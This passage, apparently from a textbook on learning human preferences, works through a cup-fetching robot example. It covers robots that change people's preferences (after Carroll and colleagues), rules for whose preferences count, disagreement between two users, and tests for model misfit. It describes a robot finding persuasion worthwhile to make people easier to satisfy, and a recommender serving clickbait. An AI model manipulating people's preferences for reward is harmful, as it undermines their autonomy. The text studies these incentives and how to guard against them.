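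The robot may also change the person's preferences itself. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent this with a **dynamic reward MDP**, in which the transition function is

$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The robot's action can now affect the next θ as well as the next state. The builder still has to decide which θ to use to evaluate the robot's behaviour. Suppose the robot in the earlier example needs three steps to persuade a person with θ = 50 not to care about the laptop. If the builder evaluates each trip by the person's θ at the time, persuasion is worthwhile for three or more trips. But by the original θ, every crossing after the persuasion is worth −7.

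Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences count.

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the robot influenced them |
| The person's at the start | Can stop them from changing their mind |
| Those they would have had without the robot | Gives up on helping them develop better preferences |
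| Those at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the robot almost nothing to do |
| Those at the next step only | Misses later harm |
| One set that the builder considers right | Requires the builder to know which set is right |
| Every set they might have, each doing at least as well as without the robot | Often allows only inaction |

A robot that counts only a person's original preferences can still end up influencing that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

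Planning over a shorter period is also only a partial solution. It rules out slow persuasion and makes persuasion that requires giving up reward less worthwhile, but it can leave out the harm that quick influence causes later. A recommender system that optimizes only for the next click will offer clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can factor in users' loss of trust.

The last rule in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy π is acceptable only if

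$$EU_\theta(\pi)\;\ge\;EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

where EU_θ is the expected return according to θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the acceptable policies, the robot picks one that no other acceptable policy beats for some θ without doing worse for another. Suppose that without the robot, the person would fetch the cup at a cost of 6 steps. The long way is then acceptable for both values of θ, but the short way isn't, because it is worth −7 if θ is 50. If fetching the cup costs only 3 steps, neither route passes, and the robot does nothing.

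Carroll and colleagues used small invented examples and assumed that the robot knows how preferences change. The difficulty is more serious because it remains even with perfect information. A builder can at least look for influence by comparing how preferences change in homes with and without the robot. The builder can also leave out actions whose main effect is to persuade people, since the cup robot doesn't need them.

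### Two people who disagree

A robot may be unsure whether one person's θ is 50 or 5 and give each value equal probability, in which case evidence can settle the question. If it serves two people, one with each value, more evidence will make their disagreement clearer but won't resolve it.

Pooling their behaviour can hide this. With β = 1, one person takes the long way on 95% of trips and the other on 18%. If they make equally many trips, together they take the long way on about 57 trips in 100, as often as the single unreliable person with θ = 50 above. A robot that assumes one person with β = 1 will again become nearly certain that θ is 5, and it will carry cups over a laptop that one of its users values highly. The builder can avoid this mistake by recording who made each trip and keeping a separate belief for each person.

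The robot still has to choose a route when both people are affected. At even odds, the long way has the higher average reward, −4 against −4.75, the same as for one person with an unknown θ. But averaging over one person's possible preferences serves that person under uncertainty, while averaging over two people makes one of them wait for the other's benefit. That is a decision about fairness, and rules other than averaging can give different answers.

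| Values of θ in the household | Best average | Best for the worst-off person | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 5 | Long | Long | Tie |
| 50, 5, 5 and 5 | Short | Long | Short |
| 100, 5 and 5 | Long | Long | Short |

Averaging also assumes that a step of waiting is equally bad for everyone, and it gives people a reason to exaggerate. In the second household, the person with θ = 50 could get the long way by behaving as if θ were 70. None of the three rules accounts for who owns the laptop, which many people would think matters most. The household could agree that no cup crosses a laptop without the laptop owner's permission. Carroll and colleagues point out that combining one person's preferences at different times resembles combining several people's preferences, but is harder because the robot can influence those preferences.

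### Testing whether any θ explains the data

To test for misfit, a builder can fit θ and β to some of the trips and predict the rest. The builder should divide the trips into groups and compare the predictions with what happened in each group, not just overall, because a flexible model can match almost any overall share of long trips. With β = 1, for example, θ = 23 reproduces the 57% exactly, whether the trips came from one person or two.

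| Group the trips by | What a poor fit may indicate |
|---|---|
| Person | Several people with different preferences |
| Date | A change in preferences |
| Chance of a spill | Uneven weighing of risk, or a mistaken belief about it |
| Other objects nearby | A missing feature |

If the builder tries many groupings, some will show a difference by chance, so the builder needs to check any pattern on new trips. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a richer set of reward functions makes misfit harder to detect, because almost any single action can be explained by some θ. Only a larger and more varied set of observations can show that no single θ explains them all.

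A robot can run a similar check while it works. Bobu and colleagues suggest that if the most likely β is below a set threshold for every θ, the robot could stop and ask, or ignore the input and continue with its original plan. For the cup robot, asking seems the better default, because a push that no θ explains well may come from someone protecting the cat, and ignoring the push could be worse than a short delay.

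If the cat always sleeps beside the laptop, the builder can't discover the missing feature just by watching the person. The builder can take the laptop off the desk and see which way the person walks. If they still go round, they were avoiding something other than the laptop.
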